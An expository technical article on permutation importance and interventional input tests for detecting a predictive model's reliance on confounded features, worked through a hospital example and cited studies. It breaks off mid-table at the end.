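# Permutation importance and interventional tests for detecting a model's reliance on confounded features

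## What it means for a model to rely on a confounded feature

A predictive model is a function fitted to recorded examples. It takes measurements of a case, called features, and estimates an outcome. Some features help the estimate because they cause the outcome. Others are correlated with the outcome only because the two share a common cause, which statisticians call confounding. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers. The stains help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but removing them would not change the risk.

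A model trained on such records may well learn to use the stains. For patients like those in the records, this may reduce accuracy only slightly. Problems arise when stains become less closely associated with smoking, for example because smokers start wearing gloves, or when someone uses the model to decide what to change. Researchers have two main ways to test whether a trained model depends on such a feature. They can shuffle the feature's values among the cases and measure how much the model's error rises, which is called permutation importance. Or they can set the feature independently of the other features it normally goes with and observe the model's output. Both methods produce a number, but its meaning depends on which of several definitions of "the model relies on this feature" is used.

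### The predictor and its error

Here, x1, x2 and so on are the features of one case, Y is the outcome, and f is the trained model, or predictor. Training is over, so f is a fixed function, and a tester feeds it inputs and reads its outputs. A loss function measures the error of a single prediction. Squared loss, for example, is (Y − f(x))². *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the risk of f as its expected loss, which is its average loss over the whole population that the data come from.

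Much confusion in this field comes from using the same letter for the model's output f(x) and the outcome Y. A feature can affect the output of a hospital's model without affecting any patient's health.

### Common causes and conditional independence

Two variables are dependent when learning the value of one changes what to expect of the other. A feature's correlates are the other features that depend on it. Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures only the straight-line part of a dependence. For example, if X is normally distributed around zero and Y = X², their correlation is zero even though X determines Y completely (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026, *Null importance*).

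Two variables can be dependent without either affecting the other. If a third variable is a cause of both, it is a confounder and accounts for at least part of their dependence.

A feature is conditionally independent of Y given the other features if, once the others are known, learning its value doesn't change what to expect of Y. Ewald and colleagues construct a small case in which Y equals X1, and X2 is X1 plus a little noise. X2 is informative about Y on its own, but it adds nothing once X1 is known. A feature can also be uninformative on its own but informative given the others. For example, if Y records whether two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone helps predict Y, but the two together determine it.

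### Seeing a value and setting it

Recorded data show what tends to accompany a value when it arises naturally, which may differ from what would follow if somebody set that value. Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to express this difference, and *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) dates the rules for calculating with it to 1995. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after an intervention has set X to x. *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models* explains that the intervention replaces whatever mechanism normally produces X with a constant. A randomised trial in which everybody complied would measure this second distribution directly. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the two as seeing and doing, using the examples of what a symptom tells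 us about a disease and whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. It classes ordinary supervised learning, the kind that produces f, as seeing.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through a diagram that shows where the two part company. A hidden common cause Z acts on three features X1, X2 and X3, and all three act on Y. Among cases where X1 happens to be high, X2 and X3 will tend to be unusual as well, because Z moved them together, so the average of Y in those cases mixes the influence of all three features. To find the effect of setting X1, one holds X1 at the chosen value and averages over X2 and X3 as they occur in the whole population:

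E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = the average of E[Y | x1, X2, X3] over the ordinary joint distribution of X2 and X3.

The intervention cuts the tie between X1 and its correlates. The tie between X2 and X3 stays as it was.

This calculation works because the diagram is given. In general, inferring the effect of an intervention from observational data requires assumptions about causal structure, as *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) stresses, and for patients or economies those assumptions are often in doubt. Intervening on a predictor is much easier, because anyone who can run f can give it any input. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm, and the only causal knowledge they need is that these inputs cause the output. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) calls the result of changing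 one input while holding the rest constant a "model intervention effect" and distinguishes it from a real-world causal effect. In its example, raising the ice-cream figure in the data can raise the predicted number of drownings, even though selling less ice cream would not prevent drownings.

### Four questions in one

Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist with a model of daily bicycle rentals, fitted to 731 observations of 12 features. She scores the features' importance with two methods. Both rank temperature, season, humidity and the time since the start of data collection among the top six, but in different orders, and she cannot tell what the disagreement means. Neither method is necessarily wrong, because a feature can matter in several senses. For each sense, Raskutti and colleagues state exactly when a feature does not matter at all. They call such a statement a null importance.

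A predictor f has functional reliance on a feature if changing that feature alone can change f's output. Otherwise the feature is irrelevant, meaning that some function g of the other features gives the same output as f for every possible input. Equivalently, the largest gap between f(x) and f(x′), over all pairs of inputs that differ only in this feature, is zero. The definition doesn't involve data, so the possible inputs include ones that never occur. Raskutti and colleagues consider a predictor that averages two features that are always equal. It returns 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for (2, 0), so it relies on the first feature, even though (2, 0) could never appear in the data.

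A feature can be associated with a model's output even if the model does not functionally rely on it. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, give the example of an image model in which a disease produces several visible findings, only some of which have a causal path to the output. The others still tend to vary with the output because the disease also causes the findings that affect it.

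Reliance can be defined by whether accuracy in predicting the recorded outcomes depends on the feature, which has two readings. The first, which permutation importance addresses, is how much worse the given predictor f does if the feature's values no longer carry their information. Raskutti and colleagues define the second, which compares the lowest risk that any predictor in a chosen class can reach with the feature and without it. The two can disagree, because a predictor may rely heavily on a feature that a better predictor could do without. The second also depends on the chosen class. Suppose X2 is the square of X1 and Y equals X2. Dropping X2 makes the prediction much worse if only straight-line formulas are allowed, but not if curves are allowed, because X1 alone then predicts Y exactly.

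We can also ask, without reference to any predictor, whether a feature carries information about the outcome Y beyond what the other features provide. It carries none exactly when it is conditionally independent of Y given the other features. If the class of predictors is rich enough and the loss rewards getting the full distribution of Y right, this holds exactly when the lowest achievable risk is the same with and without the feature. Squared loss rewards only getting the average right, so a feature that affects the spread of Y but not its average would look useless under squared loss even though it carries information.

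The final question is whether the feature causes the outcome. By Raskutti and colleagues' definition, X does not cause Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every value x. Conditional independence is not enough to determine this. For example, if X affects Y only through M, then X is a cause of Y but adds nothing to a prediction of Y once M is known.

These distinctions matter most in practice for a confounded feature, because it is associated with the outcome whatever the answers are. One of the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues comes close to this situation. Three features determine the response, each has a highly correlated proxy that does not affect the response, and twelve further features are pure noise. The proxies are irrelevant on all four counts, but ranking features by their correlation with the outcome still gave them importance. Knockoffs, a method that tests for conditional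 independence using synthetic copies of the features, scored the proxies at zero and separated them from the relevant features more reliably as the sample grew.

### "Observational" and "interventional"

Authors use the words "observational" and "interventional" in conflicting ways, which makes them confusing names for the two kinds of test. The conflict is mostly in work on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a model's output among its features. The rule requires the average output of f when only some features are known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call this average "observational" if the unknown features follow their distribution given the known ones, and "interventional" if the calculation breaks the dependence between known and unknown features.

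Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with data on 25,535 people from a United States health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while observational Shapley values gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues defend both results as answers to different needs, calling the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports an unresolved dispute over giving credit for such indirect influence. Some researchers welcome it because it can expose a proxy for a sensitive trait, and others find it paradoxical. Under either view, a model that never receives body mass index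 cannot functionally rely on it.

Other papers use "interventional" and "observational" differently. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) notes that "interventional" had come to refer only to the algorithm's inputs, and uses "causal" for interventions on features in the world. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) treats "interventional" as the general term, whose meaning depends on the assumed causal structure. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes mainstream importance methods as working purely from observational data. Permutation importance could take either label, because it needs only recorded data but also breaks the association between a feature and its correlates.

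Naming the operation is safer, so the terms below distinguish the operations. "Observational" describes only data recorded without anyone setting a feature, and an interventional test sets or redraws an input of the predictor.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Functional reliance | The output changes for some input when only this feature changes |
| Permutation importance | The rise in average error after shuffling one feature across the data, independently of everything else |
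| Conditional permutation importance | The rise in average error after redrawing the feature from its distribution given the other features |
| Input intervention | Setting or redrawing one input independently of its correlates, with all other inputs left as they were |
| Output change | The difference between outputs before and after replacing a feature, with no use of the true outcomes |
| Support | The set of feature combinations that can occur in the data |
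| Extrapolation | Prediction outside the support, or where there are almost no training data |
| Object edit | Changing the feature in the text, image or person from which the inputs come |

### A running example

Imagine a hospital that wants to predict an outcome Y from two numbers. One is a blood measurement, x1. The other, x2, is a score for the ward that took the sample. Severity of illness drives both: sicker patients have higher blood values and lie in wards with higher scores. Each number follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The outcome is

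Y = x1 + noise, where the noise has variance 0.1 and is independent of both features.

The ward score has a correlation of about 0.86 with the outcome, so anyone screening features one at a time would keep it. Among patients with a ward score of 1, the average outcome is 0.9. Suppose instead that the hospital assigned everybody a ward score of 1 and changed nothing else. The average outcome would stay at 0, because by construction the score has no effect on patients. Once x1 is known, moreover, x2 adds nothing. The best possible prediction is x1 itself, with an average squared error of 0.1, whether or not x2 is available. (Whether the blood value produces the outcome, or is merely an exact readout of the severity that does, the equation leaves open. The records would look the same.)

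So the ward score is confounded in the patients and the records, regardless of the model. Whether a model relies on it depends on f, and the four predictors under test differ in this respect.

| Predictor | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Functional reliance on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| x1 + 0.3·x2 | 1 | 0.3 | Yes |

An ordinary least-squares fit with plentiful data would produce a predictor close to x1. Other training methods can distribute the weights differently. Chen and colleagues point out that the Lasso, a linear method that pushes many weights to zero, tends to pick single features out of a correlated group, whereas the related Elastic Net spreads weight across the group. We can read the weights directly in a formula this short, but nobody can do that for a large neural network, so the tester has to infer reliance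 from how the errors or outputs respond.

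## Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a predictor's average error rises when a tester shuffles one feature's values among the cases. The error should rise if the predictor, f, owes some of its accuracy to that feature. The tester needs only a way to run f and a set of cases with known outcomes, and does not have to retrain the model.

### The procedure

1. Set aside cases that played no part in training.
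2. Run f on them and average the loss. This is the baseline error.
3. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each case receives the value of a randomly chosen case. Leave the other features and the outcomes where they are.
4. Run f on the altered cases and average the loss again.
5. Subtract the baseline error from the new error, or divide the new error by the baseline.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh shuffles and average the results.

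In the hospital example, shuffling the second column gives each patient another patient's ward score but leaves the blood value and the outcome unchanged. The column still contains the same numbers, so the ward scores keep their mean and spread, but they lose their association with both the outcome and the blood value. Some patients now have a high blood value and a low ward score, a combination that is rare in the records, and a flexible model may give erratic outputs for them. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) introduces a test that detects importance scores made unreliable this way.

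The first step guards against overfitting. A flexible model can memorise chance patterns in its training data, and shuffling a feature then raises the error on those data even if the feature doesn't help predict new cases. Ewald and colleagues cite a demonstration in which random noise features looked important on the training data. Held-out data are not strictly necessary if the class of models is simple enough for the sample size. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prove that scores from the training data are then close to the true scores for every model in the class at once. Few testers would want to rely on that condition for a large neural network.

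### From random forests to any predictor

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the method for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the class of each case. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the training data, and the cases left out of that sample are its "out-of-bag" cases. To score a variable, Breiman shuffled its values among each tree's out-of-bag cases, ran those cases down the tree and saved the votes. After the last tree, he took the class with the most votes for each case and calculated a new misclassification rate. The variable's score was the percentage increase in this rate over the out-of-bag rate without shuffling.

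In one example, Breiman predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16, so in this example the feature with high permutation importance was nearly sufficient by itself.

In a data set on diabetes, variable 2 scored highest, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% for all variables together. Adding variable 6 lowered the error to 26.4%, but adding variable 8 instead lowered it only to 29.4%, despite its higher score. Breiman explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables are identical, the trees choose each about equally often, and shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, even though the second adds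 no information to the first. A high score therefore shows that the forest uses a variable, not that a forest trained without it would predict worse.

Fisher and colleagues restated the method for any fixed predictor f and called the result model reliance. Breiman shuffled the inputs of each tree separately, whereas they shuffle the inputs of the predictor as a whole. They draw two cases, a and b, independently from the population and replace b's value of the tested feature with a's, keeping b's outcome and other features. Model reliance is the expected loss of f on this hybrid case divided by its ordinary expected loss. A value of 1 means that shuffling the feature leaves the expected loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss.

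Permutation importance, as defined earlier, is the corresponding difference. Let X−j stand for all features except the j-th, and let X′j be a value of the j-th feature taken from an independent case. Then

permutation importance of feature j = E[L(Y, f(X′j, X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(Xj, X−j))],

where L is the loss and E the average over the population.

Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio to the difference because it doesn't depend on the units of Y, so analysts can compare it across problems. They acknowledge that the difference is more stable when the baseline error is small. In the running example, permuting the ward scores raises the error of the predictor (x1 + x2)/2 from 0.15 to 0.60, a difference of 0.45 and a ratio of 4. If the noise in Y had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same predictor would still have a difference of 0.45, but its ratio would be 8.5.

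A single shuffle is one way to estimate the population value. Fisher and colleagues instead combine each case with every other case's feature value, which makes n(n − 1) hybrids for n cases. When that is too many, they swap the feature's values between two halves of the sample. Neither method ever gives a case its own value back. An ordinary shuffle does this to one case on average, which makes the expected score too small by a fraction 1/n, or a tenth with ten cases and a negligible amount with a thousand.

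In the bicycle example, the conflicting rankings came from permutation importance and from retraining the model without the feature. Fisher and colleagues point out that retraining does not measure how much either the original or the retrained model relies on that feature. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features with high permutation scores may have scored high because of information they share with other features, whereas a non-zero retraining score, if both models are the best possible, indicates that a feature carries information the others lack.

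### The formula for a linear predictor

For a linear predictor with squared loss, permutation importance reduces to a covariance. Let f(x) = β1·x1 + … + βp·xp, and suppose that the features and Y all have mean zero. Let R be the outcome minus every term of the prediction except the j-th, so that the full error is R − βj·Xj. Before shuffling, the average squared error is

E[R²] − 2·βj·Cov(R, Xj) + βj²·Var(Xj).

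After shuffling, the feature has the same variance but no covariance with R, so the middle term disappears:

E[R²] + βj²·Var(Xj).

Subtracting the first from the second gives

permutation importance of feature j = 2·βj·Cov(Y − rest of the prediction, Xj).

Fisher and colleagues prove the equivalent formula for the ratio. They note that the formula extends to additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, because shuffling a feature has the same effect as shuffling the curve's values.

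In the ward score example, x2 has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with both x1 and Y. For a model that predicts with x2 alone, the rest of the prediction is zero, so the formula gives x2 an importance of 2 · 1 · 0.9 = 1.8. For a model that predicts with the average of x1 and x2, the rest is 0.5·x1, so the importance of x2 is 2 · 0.5 · (0.9 − 0.45) = 0.45.

| Predictor | Error before | Error after shuffling x2 | Difference | Ratio |
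|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 1.8 | 7 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 4 |
| x1 + 0.3·x2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |

The score of 1.8 correctly shows that the second predictor depends on the ward score for its accuracy. All of that accuracy comes from confounding, since severity is the only link between wards and outcomes, but this can't be determined from the importance score alone. The average gives the ward score half as much weight, but its importance falls to a quarter of its previous value because the blood value now provides some of the same information. A feature's importance therefore depends on the weights of correlated features as well as its own.

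### Zero importance despite use

The predictor x1 + 0.3·x2 uses the ward score, x2. Changing a patient's ward score from −1 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.6, but shuffling the ward scores leaves the expected error at 0.19.

This happens because only noise is left to predict once the predictor has used the blood value, and the ward score is unrelated to that noise. The term 0.3·x2 therefore adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the average squared error. Shuffled ward scores have the same variance and are equally unrelated to the noise, so they add the same amount. Dropping the term would reduce the error to 0.10.

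Neither more data nor a different measure of error size, such as absolute error, would expose the reliance, because shuffling does not change the distribution of the errors. Before the shuffle, each error is the noise minus 0.3 times the patient's own ward score, and afterwards it is the noise minus 0.3 times another patient's. By Fisher and colleagues' definition, this predictor has a model reliance of 1 and so no reliance on the ward score, but only in the sense that the loss does not change. It still has functional reliance, which can do harm. If the hospital revised its scoring so that every ward's score rose by 2, the predictor's error would rise from 0.19 to 0.55.

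Such a predictor could easily arise in a second hospital that has the same distribution of features but whose wards do affect patients, so that the outcome there is x1 + 0.3·x2 plus noise. A model trained there would learn this formula, and the ward score would have an importance of 2 · 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.18. If the same model were moved to the first hospital without retraining, the ward score's importance would be zero, so permutation importance depends on the population as well as the predictor.

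When an ordinary least-squares model is tested on its own training data, a feature that varies can have an expected permutation importance of zero only if its weight is zero. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that the expected rise in squared error, summed over the cases, is then 2·βj² times the sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean, where βj is the feature's weight. This is because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature. The guarantee no longer holds if the model was fitted with a penalty on large weights, or if the test data come from a population unlike the one that supplied the training data.

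Permutation importance can also be negative, as it is for the predictor 1.2·x1 + 0.3·x2, which gives the blood value too much weight. The outcome minus 1.2·x1 has a covariance of −0.18 with the ward score, so the importance is 2 · 0.3 · (−0.18) = −0.108, and shuffling reduces the error from 0.338 to 0.23. The error falls because both terms push predictions for sick patients too high, and after the ward scores are shuffled, these two excesses no longer tend to occur in the same patients.

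Fisher and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model treats a feature as positively correlated with the outcome when the correlation is negative. They argue that a negative score usually points to a flaw in the fit. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, model reliance varies continuously with them, and the best model in the class has a reliance above 1, then some model in the class has a reliance of exactly 1 and predicts at least as well as the one with the negative score. Even so, a clearly negative score proves functional reliance just as well as a positive one does.

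### High importance without any association

A feature can have high importance even if it is useless by itself for predicting the outcome. Ewald and colleagues show this with the coin-toss case from the previous section, where Y is the exclusive-or of two tosses, X1 and X2 (1 if they differ and 0 if they match).

If the outcome is the exclusive-or of two inputs, a predictor that computes this function makes no errors. Shuffling X1 gives the predictor a wrong value half the time, and each wrong value reverses the prediction, so the misclassification rate rises from 0 to 50%, the same as guessing. With cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident errors without limit, the importance is infinite. This is desirable because the predictor needs both inputs, and screening features one at a time would have discarded them. It also means that a high score is not evidence that the feature on its own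 is associated with the outcome.

The two coins are at least jointly informative, but in another of Ewald and colleagues' examples the outcome Y is independent of both features. X1 and X2 are identical and the predictor is x1 − x2, so its output on real cases is always zero. Shuffling X1 breaks the equality and makes the output vary. If each feature has variance 1, the importance by the linear formula is 2 · 1 · Cov(Y + X2, X1) = 2.

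Ewald and colleagues found the same pattern in a model fitted to simulated data. They drew 10,000 cases in which X2 was a nearly exact copy of X1 and neither was related to Y, and fitted a linear model with interactions to 70% of them. The fitted formula contained 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, which almost cancels when the data are not shuffled. The model predicted well, with an R² of 0.9966 on the remaining cases, but permutation importance flagged both X1 and X2. The scores accurately described how the formula responds to shuffled data, but they would have misled anyone who used them to judge which features are related to Y.

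### Sampling error and significance

How much statistical analysis a score needs depends on what the tester wants to conclude from it. The tester needs none to establish functional reliance. If a fixed predictor ignores a feature, shuffling that feature cannot change any output, so the score is exactly zero in every sample. Even a score of 0.0001 therefore proves that the predictor uses the feature.

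Estimating how much the error would rise across the whole population is harder, because both the shuffle and the choice of held-out cases add random variation. For the predictor x1 + 0.3·x2, tested on 1,000 held-out patients, the true importance of the ward score is zero, but the estimate from a single shuffle has a standard error of about 0.0085. Averaging over more shuffles can only reduce this to about 0.006, because the remaining error comes from which patients are in the sample.

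An analyst who treats the repeated shuffles as independent observations and applies a t-test to them will therefore be overconfident. With 100 shuffles of the same 1,000 patients, the apparent standard error is only about 0.0006, so a score of 0.006 that arose by chance appears highly significant. A sound confidence interval must account for variation between cases. Fisher and colleagues show that, for a predictor fixed in advance, their estimates of the two errors are unbiased and approximately normal in large samples, the usual basis for confidence intervals.

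Such intervals apply to one trained model. In describing the R package *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature's importance to one model from its importance to the learning algorithm, which may produce a different model from each training sample. To estimate importance to the algorithm, the analyst repeatedly splits the data, retrains the model and recalculates the importance scores. These scores are not independent because the training sets overlap, so the package uses a t-test that corrects for the dependence. Burk and colleagues repeat two recommendations from earlier studies, one for 10 to 15 resampling rounds and the other for 25 rounds with 90% of the data used for training. They also advise correcting for the number of features tested, since at the 5% level a valid test of 100 irrelevant features would flag about five.

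Ewald and colleagues describe another approach, PIMP, which shuffles the outcome instead of the feature. The analyst retrains the model on many copies of the data with shuffled outcomes and records the importance scores that arise when no feature is associated with the outcome. A score from the original data that is well above these is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a weak safeguard for a confounded feature, because its association with the outcome is not due to chance.

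The most serious problem arises when analysts use the scores to decide whether a feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) analyses a linear model in which one feature has a true weight of zero. If the trained model gives this feature some weight and also misestimates the weights of features correlated with it, the feature's permutation importance generally does not approach zero as the test set grows, so adding test cases makes the false discovery more certain.

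The hospital example shows why correlation causes the problem. The true weights are 1 for the blood value and 0 for the ward score. Suppose a small training sample gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The importance of the ward score is then 2 · 0.1 · (0.1 · 0.9) = 0.018. If the weights are instead 1.1 and −0.1, both errors change sign and the importance is again 0.018. When two features are strongly positively correlated, a fit that gives too much weight to one usually gives too little to the other, so the errors tend to produce positive scores. This conflicts with the t-test's assumption that the scores of irrelevant features scatter around zero.

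Chamma and colleagues measured the consequences in simulations with 300 cases and 100 features, arranged in ten blocks of correlated features. Five of the features determined the outcome. They trained neural networks and tested each feature at the 5% level, once with ordinary shuffling and once with a version that preserves the correlations. The two methods ranked the features almost equally well. But as the correlation within blocks rose towards 0.8, ordinary shuffling flagged irrelevant features more than 5% of the time, while the correlation-preserving version stayed within that limit. In a second set of simulations, with a correlation of 0.8, ordinary shuffling still flagged irrelevant features too often as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 cases.

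They also compared the tests on records of 8,357 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large health database. In predicting age, the correlation-preserving test rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary shuffling had found important. The theory predicts this, although nobody knows which of those measurements are truly redundant.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, write that they know of no fully valid test for permutation importance. They trace the failure of the t-test to the influence function, which describes how much a single case shifts an estimate. This function is zero for an irrelevant feature, so the central limit theorem no longer justifies treating the estimate as normally distributed. Several of the alternatives they list have proven error rates, but the proofs are for scores that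 redraw the feature while preserving its relationship with correlated features.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues nonetheless dispute the common view, which Ewald and colleagues share, that permutation importance measures only the association between a feature on its own and the outcome. They define its target using the best possible predictor rather than the trained one. Under standard assumptions about the noise, a feature has zero importance for this ideal predictor exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. This holds in the running example, where the ideal predictor is x1 and the ward score has zero importance despite a correlation of 0.86 with the outcome. They also expect well-trained models to approach the ideal, and report supporting experiments with several kinds of model. However, an auditor cannot assume that a particular model is close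 to the ideal. In the example, the average of the two features is reasonably accurate, with an error of 0.15 against the ideal 0.10, but it gives the redundant ward score an importance of 0.45.

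## Setting a feature independently of its correlates

Permutation importance misses the reliance of the model x1 + 0.3·x2 on the ward score. A tester can detect it without any outcome data by changing one patient's ward score, leaving the blood value alone and seeing that the output changes. This test, called an input intervention, separates two numbers that normally rise and fall together. Janzing and colleagues explain why the tester should leave the blood value unchanged, even though a patient with a different ward score would probably have a different blood value too.

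### Why the other inputs stay as they were

They argue that a predictor's inputs cause its output, because the software calculates the output from them. This holds even if causation in the world runs the other way. For example, a disease causes symptoms, but the recorded symptoms cause a model's diagnosis.

The next premise is that an input is distinct from the real attribute it records. The number in a hospital's file normally matches the patient's true blood value, but a tester can enter 2 for a patient whose true value is 1. In Janzing and colleagues' diagram, an arrow runs from each real attribute to its input, and from each input to the output. No arrow connects one input to another, so the inputs are correlated only because the real attributes are.

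Setting an input removes the arrow that leads to it from the real attribute and changes nothing else in the diagram. Typing a new ward score alters neither the patient's blood nor the number that records it. The remaining inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. If a tester sets a group of inputs T to the values xT, it follows that

E[f(X) | do(XT = xT)] = the average of f(xT, Xrest) over the ordinary joint distribution of the other inputs.

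Statisticians call this ordinary distribution, which ignores the values chosen for T, the marginal distribution. The conditional distribution describes only the cases where T has the chosen values. Suppose the predictor is (x1 + x2)/2. If the tester sets the ward score to 1 and averages over all patients' blood values, the average output is 0.5. Among patients whose ward score is already 1, the average output is 0.95, which is 0.45 higher because their blood values are higher.

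The same kind of formula gave the effect of X1 on Y earlier, but it relied on a causal diagram that someone had to supply. Here the diagram describes a computer program, so anyone who runs the program knows the diagram. The result is the same whether severity drives both measurements or the ward affects the blood.

The premise most likely to fail is that no input affects another. Suppose a program asks for height and weight, calculates body mass index from them, and passes all three numbers to f. Entering a new weight then changes the index too. A tester can hold the index constant to see whether f uses weight directly, but this doesn't show what would happen if a nurse entered a different weight. Before testing, the tester has to decide whether the inputs are the numbers people enter or the numbers f receives.

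### Credit for an unused feature

Janzing and colleagues use a small example to show a problem with conditional averages. X1 and X2 are bits that are always equal, with probability 1/2 that both are 0 and probability 1/2 that both are 1. The predictor is f(x1, x2) = x1, which does not depend on x2.

They compute the Shapley value of x2, which is its average contribution over the two orders in which someone could learn the bits. Before learning either, the expected output is 1/2. With conditional averages, learning x2 first reveals x1 as well, so the expected output moves from 1/2 to x1. Learning x2 second changes nothing, because the output is already known. The Shapley value of x2 is the average of these two contributions:

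½ · (x1 − 1/2) + ½ · 0 = x1/2 − 1/4.

The credit for x2 is 1/4 when both bits are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. The same calculation gives x1 the same credit, although x1 alone determines the output. With marginal averages, fixing x2 doesn't change the distribution of x1, so the expected output stays at 1/2, x2 gets zero credit, and x1 gets all of it.

The result only seems to contradict the property of Shapley values that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues note that this property applies to the game, not to f. When the game uses conditional averages, x2 contributes to it because x2 carries information about x1.

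They also compared the two approaches in experiments with linear models. In one, they repeatedly drew four features at random from smartphone motion data with 10,299 records and trained a linear model to predict one feature from the other three. They took the correct credit for a feature to be its weight times its distance from its average, and conditional Shapley values often differed from this. The experiment cannot settle which approach is right because, as Chen and colleagues point out, this credit is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so using it as the standard assumes that the marginal approach is correct. The two-bit example is better evidence, since nobody disputes that f ignores x2.

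### Quantitative Input Influence

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) already contained all their ideas, at least implicitly. That paper proposes a family of measures for auditing automated decisions. The auditor first picks a quantity of interest, such as the share of women whom a classifier approves. The auditor then replaces one input, in every case, with an independent random draw from that input's own distribution. The input's influence is the difference between the quantity on the real cases and its value after the replacement.

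Suppose, for example, that a moving company uses a classifier to hire staff. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. The classifier approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number approved stays the same. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, women's hiring increases by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the approval of women more than gender does. This might matter in court because US law can accept business necessity as a defence.

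Datta and colleagues tested the idea on two data sets, one from the US census, for predicting income, and one from a survey of young Americans, for predicting arrests. They trained four kinds of classifier on each, once with gender as an input and once without. Withholding gender changed the correlation between gender and the classifier's decisions by at most 0.013 in the eight comparisons. They also measured average influence, here the probability that randomly replacing an input's value changes a person's classification. For gender this was between 0.012 and 0.149 when the classifier received it, and necessarily 0 when it did not. The correlation is therefore no guide to whether a classifier uses gender.

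A random replacement can also understate reliance on a feature with few possible values. About 67% of the people in the census data were men, so a randomly drawn gender matches the recorded one 56% of the time, and those trials leave the input unchanged. Datta and colleagues allow other interventions, such as setting an input to a fixed default.

Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, show why the auditor has to create unusual cases. In their example, older loan applicants have high incomes and younger ones have low incomes. One classifier uses only income, another only age, and a third uses both. All three make nearly the same decisions about real applicants, so no amount of data on those decisions would reveal which classifier a bank is using. Varying income while holding age fixed distinguishes them, which matters because the bank may be able to justify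 a decision based on income more easily than one based on age.

### One shuffle, two scores

Datta and colleagues remark that permuting a feature amounts to drawing it independently from its own distribution. Shuffling the ward scores is therefore itself an input intervention. Unlike a shuffle, independent draws may repeat some recorded scores and omit others, but this makes little difference in a large sample.

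Permutation importance and an interventional test that redraws the feature at random thus run the predictor on the same altered cases, but they score the results differently. Permutation importance measures the rise in error against the recorded outcomes, while the interventional test measures the change in output. Sen and colleagues describe both as instances of one general scheme, in which permutation importance measures the difference in accuracy and average influence measures the share of classifications that change.

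*Explaining by Removing* (2020) extends this comparison to 26 explanation methods and classifies them by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results. Permutation tests and KernelSHAP, a widely used program for Shapley values, both remove features by drawing replacement values from the marginal distribution. But a permutation test removes one feature and measures the loss over a whole data set, while KernelSHAP removes many combinations of features and measures a single prediction.

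For squared loss, a short calculation links the two scores. Let Δ be the change in a case's output when the shuffle replaces its feature. The error was Y − f(X) and becomes Y − f(X) − Δ. Squaring both, averaging and subtracting gives

permutation importance = E[Δ²] − 2·E[(Y − f(X))·Δ].

The first term is the mean squared output change. The second term, labelled "correction" in the table's heading, is positive if the changes tend to move outputs towards the recorded outcomes.

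For a linear predictor that gives the ward score weight β2, the mean squared output change is 2·β2², because the difference between two independent ward scores has variance 2.

| Predictor | Mean squared output change | Correction | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
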